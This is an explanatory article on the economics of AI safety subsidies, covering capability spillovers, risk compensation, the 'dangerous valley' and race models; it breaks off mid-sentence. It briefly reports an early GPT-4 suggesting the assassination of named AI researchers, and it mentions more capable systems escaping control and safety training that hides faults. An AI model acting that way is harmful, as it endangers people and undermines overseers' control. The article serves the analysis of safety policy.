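# Subsidies for AI safety research that also advances AI capabilities

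## What safety subsidies are meant to do and how they could raise risk

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. A safety subsidy is money, tax relief or compute (the chips and running time that AI work consumes) that lowers the cost of this research. It can go to the companies that build AI systems or to outside researchers. The standard public economics argument for these subsidies is that companies do less safety work than would be good for society, so governments and foundations should make it cheaper.

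Much safety research also makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their improvement, an effect called a capability spillover. More capable systems can be more dangerous and more attractive to build and release, so a subsidy may pay for both protection and extra hazard.

### Why developers do too little safety work

A company that builds an AI system collects the revenue from it but bears only part of the harm it causes. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented to them. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. Competition adds to the cost of caution, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers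 to a less careful one.

The threat of a lawsuit does little to make a company weigh the full harm of a catastrophe. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that costs a hundred times its assets hurts its owners about as much as one that merely bankrupts it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law article on frontier AI, calls such companies "judgment-proof" and cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the effect. Rivalry also distorts companies' incentives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models several AI labs for which a catastrophe at any one would wipe out the stakes of all. When a lab speeds up, it counts only its own share of the added danger (a third, if there are three equal labs) but gets the full benefit of its improved chance of winning the market.

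Safety knowledge also has some features of a public good, which many can use at once and few can be kept from using. Once a lab publishes a safety technique, its rivals can copy it at little cost, so the lab that paid for the discovery receives only a fraction of its value. The insurance article argues that this problem is worst for exploratory research, which has large upfront costs and benefits that spread to everyone, and it calls public grants essential for such work. It makes an exception for small improvements to established methods, which companies have already refined at their own expense.

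Safety investment can fall short even without copying. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier's safety work benefits all of its customers, but it bargains over fees with each one separately and recovers only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's own profits. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice but not catastrophic risk, so any harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders is additional to this shortfall.

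The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian subsidy, which pays a developer an amount equal to the benefit its safety work brings to others. A profit-seeking company would then choose the amount of safety work that is best for society. This result assumes that the work has no harmful side effects that the subsidy ignores, which is in doubt when safety research also advances AI capabilities.

### Four forms of subsidy

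**Grants to outside researchers** pay universities and nonprofit groups to do safety research. They suit exploratory research that no company would fund, but nobody has to use the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

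Some subsidies provide **cheaper inputs**, such as discounted compute, that developers use for all their research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how discounted compute affects a race between developers. Each developer chooses whether to use the cheaper chips to make its system safer or more powerful. General tax credits for research and development leave developers the same choice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* puts the increase in research investment across all fields from the American credit at between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to costs. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to update a computer-related rule for this credit, a request that Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supported.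 Such an update would make AI research cheaper without favouring safety.

**Subsidies restricted to safety work** limit what the money can buy. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research and responsible development, on condition that the company publishes its findings. The restriction's effectiveness depends on how well safety work is defined. Outsiders can detect and count compute, but Gan (2026) observes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is harder to tell from capability research, and that even legitimate safety research can advance capability. To limit this overlap, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general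 capability stays below a fixed ceiling.

**Subsidies conditional on a safety standard** pay developers only if they meet the standard. A developer that did the required research and then released a dangerous system could keep a restricted subsidy, but it would be denied a conditional one or have to repay it. The closest existing proposal, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), combines a tax credit for safety research with rules that take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Of the four forms of subsidy, only this one needs a safety test that regulators can trust.

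### RLHF and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to separate safety from usefulness. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers with high scores. The effect depends on what the raters reward. Researchers have used RLHF both to improve summaries and to make models decline harmful requests (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023, *Safeguarding the safeguards*). OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 helpful, without also training it to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, this early version suggested assassinating leading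 AI researchers, whom it named. A further round of RLHF then made the model more harmless.

Making a system safer can reduce its performance or require extra money or time. This burden is called the alignment tax, or the "safety tax" by Jensen and colleagues. The tax is negative when the safer system also performs better. Researchers dispute whether this is true of RLHF, and how much RLHF has contributed to risk overall. If the tax is positive, developers have a reason to avoid the method, and a subsidy may change what they do. If it is negative, they have a commercial reason to adopt the method without a subsidy, and the method's commercial appeal could also bring more investment into AI. The methods that least need a subsidy may therefore have the largest side effects.

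### How funded safety work could add risk

Guest and colleagues describe several ways that alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, could backfire. They wrote for the governments and foundations that fund it. They give mechanisms and examples but do not estimate how large the effects would be, and they expect that funders can manage the problems well enough for the research to be very beneficial overall.

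Safety research could raise risk if its findings also improve AI capabilities. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing, could help detect deceptive systems, but it could also help engineers design more capable ones. Guest and colleagues cite a team that improved models' ability to handle long inputs and credited interpretability work as an indispensable inspiration. They also argue that such accidental contributions may add little, because many people are already trying to improve capabilities directly.

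**Better products bring revenue and investment.** If RLHF makes a chatbot more useful, more people pay for it, and the developer has more to spend on training its successor. Rivals also respond, as when Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned more of its effort to AI products after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A more useful system can also help with AI research, which shortens the time to the next system.

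**Developers release systems they would otherwise have held back.** Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". As an invented example, suppose that releasing a system is worth $100 million to its developer and $200 million to society as a whole, and that a disaster would cost the developer $500 million and society $100 billion. The developer gains from a release whenever the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only when it is below 0.2%. At a 30% chance, the developer holds the system back. If safety research then cuts the chance to 10%, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of $10 billion where before it faced none. The harm comes from stopping partway, since more safety work would eventually bring the chance below 0.2%.

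In this example, the developer knows the odds but does not bear the full loss. A developer can also misjudge the odds if safety training removes a system's visible faults but leaves hidden ones.

A subsidy adds no safety if it only replaces money the developer would have spent on the work anyway. This is called crowding out. Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the funding. In Tsoy's model, crowding out can be complete. The firms that build products aim for a certain total level of protection and add to what the supplier provides until they reach it. As long as they are still adding protection, a subsidy that leads the supplier to do more leads them to do correspondingly less, and the total does not change. A subsidy to the firms themselves does raise the total in that case. Crowding out wastes public money, but it adds risk only if the developer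 spends the savings on capabilities. ARI's proposed credit is meant to prevent crowding out by requiring spending above the previous year's level, but a company that had already planned an increase would still receive the credit.

### Three meanings of complementarity

Two things are complements when more of one makes the other more productive or more attractive. Arguments about safety subsidies involve three such relations, which are easy to confuse.

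Safety work may raise performance, as in the RLHF example, making the alignment tax negative. The performance gain gives developers their own reason to do safety work, and it also makes capability spillovers possible.

Higher performance may make safety cheaper or dearer. Here the influence runs in the other direction, from what the system can do to the effort needed to make it safe. Jensen and colleagues write the relation as

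s = A · X<sup>α</sup> · p<sup>−θ</sup>

where s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, X is the compute it spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The number θ (theta) carries the relation. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds. A developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster has odds of 9 to 1; after its system doubles in performance they are 4.5 to 1, and the chance falls to about 82%. With α at one half, the developer would need four times as much safety compute to get back to 90%. If θ is negative, performance helps. There are reasons for either sign: a more capable system may be better at escaping control, but it may also be able to assist with safety research.

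Both relations can hold at once. RLHF might make today's model more useful and thereby help finance a more powerful successor that is harder to make safe. A funder who hears that safety and capability are "complementary" needs to know whether the claim is about the effect of safety work on capability or the effect of capability on safety.

One developer's choice may also change what its rival wants to do. Economists call two companies' choices strategic complements if more caution by one makes the other want to be more cautious too. The term describes behaviour, and it may or may not apply whatever the technology is like. In the race that Gan models, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that pace. Their response depends on how the prize for winning is structured, and it need not reinforce the first lab's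 restraint. A subsidy that makes one developer more careful could therefore make others more careful or give a rival the chance to get ahead.

### Adding up the effects

The net effect of a subsidy on risk is the direct reduction minus the offsets. Additionality complicates the sum slightly, because work that would have happened anyway would have had its side effects anyway too. A simple version is

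net reduction in risk = a × (D − K − R − L) − F

Here a is the share of the funded work that is additional. D is the risk that the work would remove if it changed nothing else. K is the risk added by its capability findings, R the risk added through revenue and investment, and L the risk added by releases that would not otherwise have happened. F is the risk added when the subsidy frees up developers' own money and they spend it on capability. Rivals' reactions can change any of these terms.

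Suppose, for illustration, that a programme would directly cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, with offsets of 0.3 points for findings, 0.4 for investment and 0.5 for releases. The net reduction is 0.8 points. If only half of the work is additional, the reduction falls to 0.4 points, and if freed money adds 0.1 points of risk, it falls to 0.3. If the offset for releases were 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the same programme would raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points.

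The sum also separates total risk from differential progress, which is progress in safety relative to capability. Guest and colleagues advise funders to favour work with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. A high ratio keeps K and R small but does much less to limit L, because even a pure safety gain can lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back.

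## One developer: when safer technology leads to more risk-taking

A developer that takes more risk because its technology has become safer is engaging in risk compensation, like a driver who goes faster in a car with better brakes. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) shows that this extra risk-taking can more than cancel out a safety gain, even if the developer is rational. He models a single lab that has no rivals and judges the danger correctly. In the case he considers typical, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

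### A lab that chooses how far to go

People outside the lab first do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which measures how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys the system. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

P = e<sup>−C/S</sup>

If C is zero, survival is certain. Raising C lowers the probability, but less steeply when S is large.

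Trammell sets the value of a catastrophe to the lab at zero and the value of life without AI at k. A safe system of capability C is worth C + k. (He measures capability in units of the lab's own satisfaction, so each extra unit adds the same value by definition.) The lab maximises the value of a good outcome times the probability of getting it:

(C + k) · e<sup>−C/S</sup>

A small increase in C raises the value of a good outcome in the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival in the proportion 1/S. The lab keeps raising C until these two proportions are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its choice is therefore

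C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. The probability of survival is then e<sup>−(1 − k/S)</sup>, and the effect of safety work depends on the sign of k.

If k is zero, the lab thinks life without AI is no better than a catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and survival stays at about 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, survival falls as S grows. With k = 1, when S rises from 2 to 4, the lab raises C from 1 to 3, and survival drops from 61% to 47%. More safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, and even then survival never gets above 37%.

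The table gives the probability of survival, with the lab's choice of C in brackets. In the last column, C cannot exceed 1.

| Safety work S | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 1, C capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% (2) | 37% (1) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| 2 | 22% (3) | 37% (2) | 61% (1) | 61% (1) |
| 4 | 29% (5) | 37% (4) | 47% (3) | 78% (1) |
| 8 | 32% (9) | 37% (8) | 42% (7) | 88% (1) |

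The result for positive k arises because such a lab has something to lose. When S is low, it deploys nothing and everyone survives. Safety work removes its reason for holding back, so it deploys and takes on some risk.

With k = 1, the lab's expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when S goes from 2 to 4. If it had left C at 1, the probability of survival would have risen to 78%, but its expected value would have risen only to 1.56. So the fall in survival is a loss only to people who give survival more weight than the lab does, for instance because they care more about future generations. Trammell's advice is for readers who want to maximise the probability of survival.

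The order of moves also matters. If the lab settled on C first and outsiders then added safety work, the work would simply help. Trammell thinks reality lies between these two cases, since labs respond to safety work after a lag. He also assumes that the lab does no safety work of its own, so outside work can't crowd it out.

### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who wants two goods, capability and survival, and has to give up some of one to get more of the other. If the lab insists on a 61% chance of survival, it can have a C of 1 when S is 2, and a C of 2 when S is 4. At that chance of survival, doubling the safety work means the lab gives up half as much survival for a small increase in capability.

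A shopper who finds carrots at half price will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number, depending on how readily the shopper swaps one vegetable for the other. Similarly, when S doubles, a lab with k = 0 doubles C, which leaves survival unchanged. A lab with k = 1 swaps more readily. It has to double C + k, so if C starts at 1, the sum rises from 2 to 4 and C triples, which lowers survival. In Trammell's analogy, safety work is an improvement in carrot farming, which a government should fund if it wants people to have more carrots (capability) but not if it wants them to have more potatoes (survival).

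One commenter on the post objected that the survival formula attaches some danger to any positive C, although some uses of AI clearly pose no threat of existential catastrophe. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. He also tried the formula P = 1 − C²/S, in which danger rises slowly at first as C increases from zero. With k = 0, the probability of survival again does not depend on S, but it is now two thirds. The result arises because safety work helps more at high levels of capability than at low ones. Some of this difference is hard to avoid, because survival is already certain at C = 0 and safety work cannot improve it.

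The result also doesn't depend on the lab judging the danger correctly. Suppose it always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 it then chooses C = 2S − 1, and survival still falls, from 22% to 17%, as S goes from 2 to 4. Both figures are much lower than when the lab judges the danger correctly. Compensation gets stronger if the lab overrates the effect of *additional* safety work. A lab that thinks doubling S justifies four times as much capability will raise C far too much each time S increases.

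### What changes when capability has a ceiling

So far, C could grow without limit, and each additional unit was worth the same to the lab. Trammell considers this unrealistic. Building and running AI systems costs money, so even a lab with no safety worries would stop increasing C at some point. If C cannot exceed 1, a lab with k = 1 reaches that limit when S is 2. Raising S to 4 then leaves C at 1 and raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%.

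As safety work increases, the chance of survival follows a U shape. The first safety work lowers it by taking the lab from deploying nothing to deploying something. Once the lab is doing everything it would do if there were no danger, further safety work only raises the chance of survival. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once flying was safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

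Trammell's example of the opposite case is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol largely because its dangers put most people off. He expects that if someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

A regulator can also impose a ceiling. In Gan's model of how a regulated lab divides its compute, extra safety work that doesn't change when new capabilities arrive cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

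Compensation is therefore likely to exceed the safety gain only if the lab prefers life without AI to catastrophe and safety worries are keeping it far below its ceiling. Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial, because the second condition often fails and responses take time.

### Whether labs are holding back

The main objection in the comments was about that ceiling. If labs are already going nearly as fast as they can, they have no "meaningful restraint" to relax, so safety work is straightforwardly good. The commenter doubted that labs had any such restraint in 2024 and thought they might never have any.

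Trammell largely agreed about 2024, and edited the post to say that he did not know whether the effect was a big deal for AI. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. AI systems at the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety worries did little to hold labs back. If a later system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk, safety could become the main constraint on a lab, and compensation would then be strong.

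Something like this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In June, according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), it released a version called Claude Fable 5, designed to block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) also describes the launch as following the safeguards. Anthropic therefore held back for about two months, and safety work helped end the delay. It is harder to say whether total risk went up, because the guardrails made the release acceptable to Anthropic but also blocked the uses that had worried it most. In Trammell's terms, they were partly an increase in S and partly a cap on C.

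Another commenter questioned whether labs and safety researchers want different things. People at labs may weigh benefits and dangers much as safety researchers do, but believe the danger is smaller. Trammell thought their preferences do differ on average, but accepted that the disagreement about the size of the danger could matter more. Even then, labs would still compensate for safety work by taking more risk, because a lab that underrates the danger by a constant factor responds to S in the same direction as one that judges it correctly.

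### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the lab can adjust its capability by any amount. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a developer releases a system that is safe enough for itself but not for society. This can happen even if the developer's only choice is whether to deploy.

Suppose a successful deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society as a whole, while in an accident the developer loses 20 and society loses 200. If the probability of an accident is p, the developer's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive if p is below one third. Society's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 200p, which is positive only if p is below about 5%. The valley is the range between those two figures, where the developer expects to gain from deploying but society expects to lose.

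| Accident risk | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Decision | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | holds back | 0 |
| 30% | +1 | deploys | −53 |
| 20% | +4 | deploys | −32 |
| 10% | +7 | deploys | −11 |
| 4% | +8.8 | deploys | +1.6 |

A safety advance that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% thus leaves society worse off by 32. But if the system is already in use at a risk of 30%, the same research makes society better off by 21, because it cuts the expected loss from 53 to 32. In Trammell's model without a ceiling, by contrast, any further safety work lowers the chance of survival once the lab has started to deploy.

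Guest and colleagues point out that a valley can also occur earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system, because a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous before release. Anyone with a say in the decision, including regulators and the public, can be caught in a valley if their own losses from an accident would be smaller than society's.

Guest and colleagues propose remedies that target the decision to deploy rather than the technology. A licensing authority could refuse deployments that are too risky for society. A "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above some very high level, would make gambling less attractive. In the example, a developer that could keep only 5 of its 10 would deploy below a risk of 20% instead of 33%, and one that could keep only 1 would apply the same 5% limit as society. They also favour limits on who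 can deploy at all, such as controls on large computing clusters and better protection against the theft of models, because one reckless actor is enough to push everyone into the valley.

The valley would be narrower if accidents hurt developers badly. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He expects people to adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, and more so as the stakes rise. He therefore worries more about systems that behave well enough to be attractive but are still dangerous than about systems that misbehave too often to be useful.

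### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that work on "legible" safety problems has low or even negative value. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers understand, and they are unlikely to allow deployment until someone has solved them. Other problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

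This could happen with the numbers from the valley. Suppose a system has a visible fault that carries a 40% risk and a hidden one that carries a 15% risk. The developer holds the system back because of the fault it can see. If researchers fix that fault completely, the developer believes the system is safe and deploys it, and society's expected loss rises from zero to 21.5.

Several readers doubted that visible problems stop anyone from deploying AI. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with its chatbot Grok. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. This keeps the argument consistent, but it may then apply to very little safety work, because solving a problem can only do harm in this way if the problem would have delayed deployment. Trammell's critic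 made the same point about restraint.

### A stronger claim that assumes failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an argument against safety measures that doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to them. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so her fall is worse. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as systems grow more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes it more destructive.

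Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Others accept that there will be a failure but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. "Holists" think it is a mistake to focus on the first failure, since people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues find all three replies inadequate. They argue against the optimists that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, which destruction does not.

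These are reasons to expect failures, but the argument assumes that a disaster must eventually happen. If safety work can lower the probability that one *ever* happens, the benefit may outweigh the greater damage from a later disaster. In Trammell's model with a ceiling on C, for example, the probability of survival approaches 100% as S grows. His argument and the valley are easier to defend because they do not assume that disaster is inevitable.

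### Which safety work these arguments favour

Trammell advises looking for work that makes survival easier without making it easier to advance capabilities. The ideal project greatly improves the safety of a moderately capable system that the lab was going to deploy anyway, but does little for the more powerful system that the lab is holding back out of fear. He admits that much work already goes into systems that are close to release, so an outsider's contribution there is more likely to replace something the lab would have done. He also prefers work that labs will take a long time to exploit, since the risk is lower in the meantime.

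Information about danger can help without making any system safer. One example is the lab with k = 1 that believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. At S = 4 it chooses a C of 7, and survival is 17%. If tests of its models correct the mistake, it cuts C to 3 and survival rises to 47%. Trammell mentions model evaluations as one way to do this. "Model organisms", which are small AI systems that researchers build to show a dangerous failure, could serve the same purpose, and Guest and colleagues list them among the projects likely to reduce risk by more than they add usefulness. Dai considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it. The commenter who doubted that labs were holding back thought that much technical safety research already helps in this way, by giving people a shared picture of the risk so that the most optimistic developer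 is less likely to press ahead alone. Evidence that reassures a lab may instead lead it to go further.

Measures that protect society after an accident also help society in the valley example. If better defences cut society's loss from 200 to 30 and leave the developer's at 20, the developer behaves as before, but deployment at a 20% risk now brings society a gain of 2 instead of a loss of 32.

When research does make a withheld system safer, a funder has reason to ask whether the project and the work likely to follow it can cross the valley before the developer deploys. If they cannot, the funder can still pair the research with a licence requirement or another limit on deployment.

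## Competing developers: when a subsidy lowers risk

A developer with rivals has a reason to hurry that Trammell's single lab lacked, because a less careful competitor may win if the developer spends more on safety. Economists study this problem with race models, in which developers choose how much to spend on safety and how much on winning, and a disaster would harm all of them. In these models, the effect of a subsidy depends largely on what developers do with the money it saves them.

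Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose model Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each developer has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens. If developers know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

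Δ/e

or full safety if its lead Δ over the runner-up is larger than e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a developer minds a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With n developers and μ no larger than e, the average probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If e is 1 and μ is 0.5, the risk is 83% with two developers and 92% with five.

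Cheaper safety corresponds to a higher μ, because it makes differences in capability larger relative to the cost of safety. Raising μ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the risk in a two-developer race from 92% to 83%. Cheaper safety always lowers risk in this model, but only because capability is fixed, so developers cannot use what they save on safety to build a more powerful system.

### Cheaper compute for every developer

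The race that Jensen and colleagues model gives developers this choice. Each one buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X<sub>p</sub>) and safety (X<sub>s</sub>):

p = B · X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · p<sup>−θ</sup>

The second equation appeared earlier, where s is the odds of no disaster and θ is the effect of performance on safety. The first is its counterpart for performance, where B and β describe how productive spending on performance is. Jensen and colleagues chose this form for performance because experiments on neural networks show a similar pattern. They have less evidence that the form fits safety, and it comes from a few benchmarks.

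A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and the probability σ that none does is the product of their separate probabilities, s/(1 + s). Each developer maximises

u = σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

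Winning is worth 1, and a developer loses d in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. They look for Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B<sup>θ</sup>) · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · X<sub>p</sub><sup>−θβ</sup>

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds change by a factor of c<sup>α − θβ</sup>. The odds improve if θ is below α/β and worsen if it is above. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold for identical developers in a race, where cheaper compute raises safety only if θ is below α/β. They checked this and their other claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them.

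Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. Doubling all inputs then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, but by 0.84 if θ is 1.5. A developer's 90% chance of avoiding disaster becomes 91.5% in the first case and 88.3% in the second.

So discounted compute lowers risk only if safety keeps up with performance. If θ is above the threshold, making compute more expensive lowers risk. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ, but they think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely.

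The number of competitors may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and capability.

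Above the critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also moves spending from safety to speed. Dziuda therefore suggests combining support for developers with limits on their number. A compute subsidy could lose some of its benefit if it drew new firms into the race.

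### Cheaper compute for safety only

A restricted subsidy lowers the price of X<sub>s</sub> but not the price of X<sub>p</sub>. The table below gives illustrative figures calculated from the equations above; Jensen and colleagues do not report them. Two identical developers each start with odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81%. Both α and β are 0.5, and in a disaster a developer loses only the prize it might have won (d = 0).

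| Change | Chance of no disaster, θ = 0.5 | Chance of no disaster, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| All compute at half price | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| Safety compute at half price | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Both developers double safety compute and change nothing else | 86.0% | 86.0% |

The restricted subsidy lowers risk at both values of θ, while the general one raises it at the higher value. The restricted subsidy lowers risk by less than the last row shows, because developers adjust. At θ = 1.5, each increases its safety compute by 73% instead of doubling it, since extra safety is worth less to a developer that is already safer. Each also puts 11% more compute into performance, because greater performance now adds less danger.

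Capability spillovers weaken the case for the restricted subsidy. As a further illustration, which also goes beyond what Jensen and colleagues model, suppose that safety compute raises performance directly:

p = B · X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> · X<sub>s</sub><sup>γ</sup>

The number γ (gamma) measures the spillover. Safety compute now affects the odds in two ways. It improves them through α, but it also raises performance, which makes the system harder to keep safe. Together these effects give

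s = (A/B<sup>θ</sup>) · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α − θγ</sup> · X<sub>p</sub><sup>−θβ</sup>

Extra safety spending therefore improves the odds directly only if α is greater than θγ. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, the spillover outweighs the safety benefit when γ exceeds one third. Doubling safety compute multiplies the odds by 1.15 if γ is 0.2 and by 0.93 if γ is 0.4. If θ is 0.5, γ has to exceed 1 for the spillover to outweigh the benefit.

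These multipliers leave out the developers' reactions. With those included and the same starting point as in the table, halving the price of safety compute raises the chance of no disaster from 81% to 82.5% if γ is 0.2, but lowers it to 80.2% if γ is 0.4. Both developers get the spillover, so neither gains an advantage from it, but both end up with more powerful systems.

A funder would need to know both γ and θ to apply this condition. A large spillover does little harm if more capable systems are no harder to make safe, but even a modest one can be harmful if they are much harder. The condition leaves out any revenue or investment that more capable systems attract.

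### Subsidies to one developer

A government or a cloud company could also discount compute for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as desired. The developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can shift its attention from performance to safety and use the cheap compute to reach a very high safety standard.

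Unless θ is low, safety falls as the favoured developer's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when the discount is very large. The result for very large discounts assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If the favoured developer wanted more powerful AI for its own sake, it might keep spending on performance after its rivals could no longer compete.

To study modest subsidies, Jensen and colleagues compare developers that pay half price with developers that pay full price. In one example, the leader gets twice as much performance from the same compute as its rival. If θ is moderately high, subsidising only the leader is best, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. Subsidising the laggard would make the race closer. If θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is best, though subsidising the leader is still better than subsidising the laggard.

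When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is safer than helping the leader. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's corner-cutting matters less, and helping the leader is better for any θ above −1.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful of two developers can make things worse. In one example, the careful developer correctly estimates how productive safety spending is, while the other thinks safety is easier than it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better when the other is wildly overconfident, but subsidising the other can be better when it is only somewhat overconfident. If either developer can cause a disaster, even wild overconfidence in one does not guarantee that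 subsidising the careful one is better.

The same problem arises if the careful developer expects to lose more in a disaster than the reckless one does. Subsidising the careful developer leads the reckless one to cut safety to keep up. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy instead, its lead reduces its need to take risks, and the careful one cuts safety less in response than the reckless one would have. Under many of the parameter values Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the reckless developer was safer. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, because the one behind may trade safety for performance to catch up.

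These results apply to developers that want to win and value safety because a disaster would make winning worth less. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some conditions. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The case for funding such a project is therefore stronger than the case for subsidizing whichever commercial developer seems most responsible.

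### Subsidies and penalties tied to certified safety

In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises later work with Trager and Emery-Xu on policies that attach conditions to the money. They compare three policies with a plain compute subsidy:

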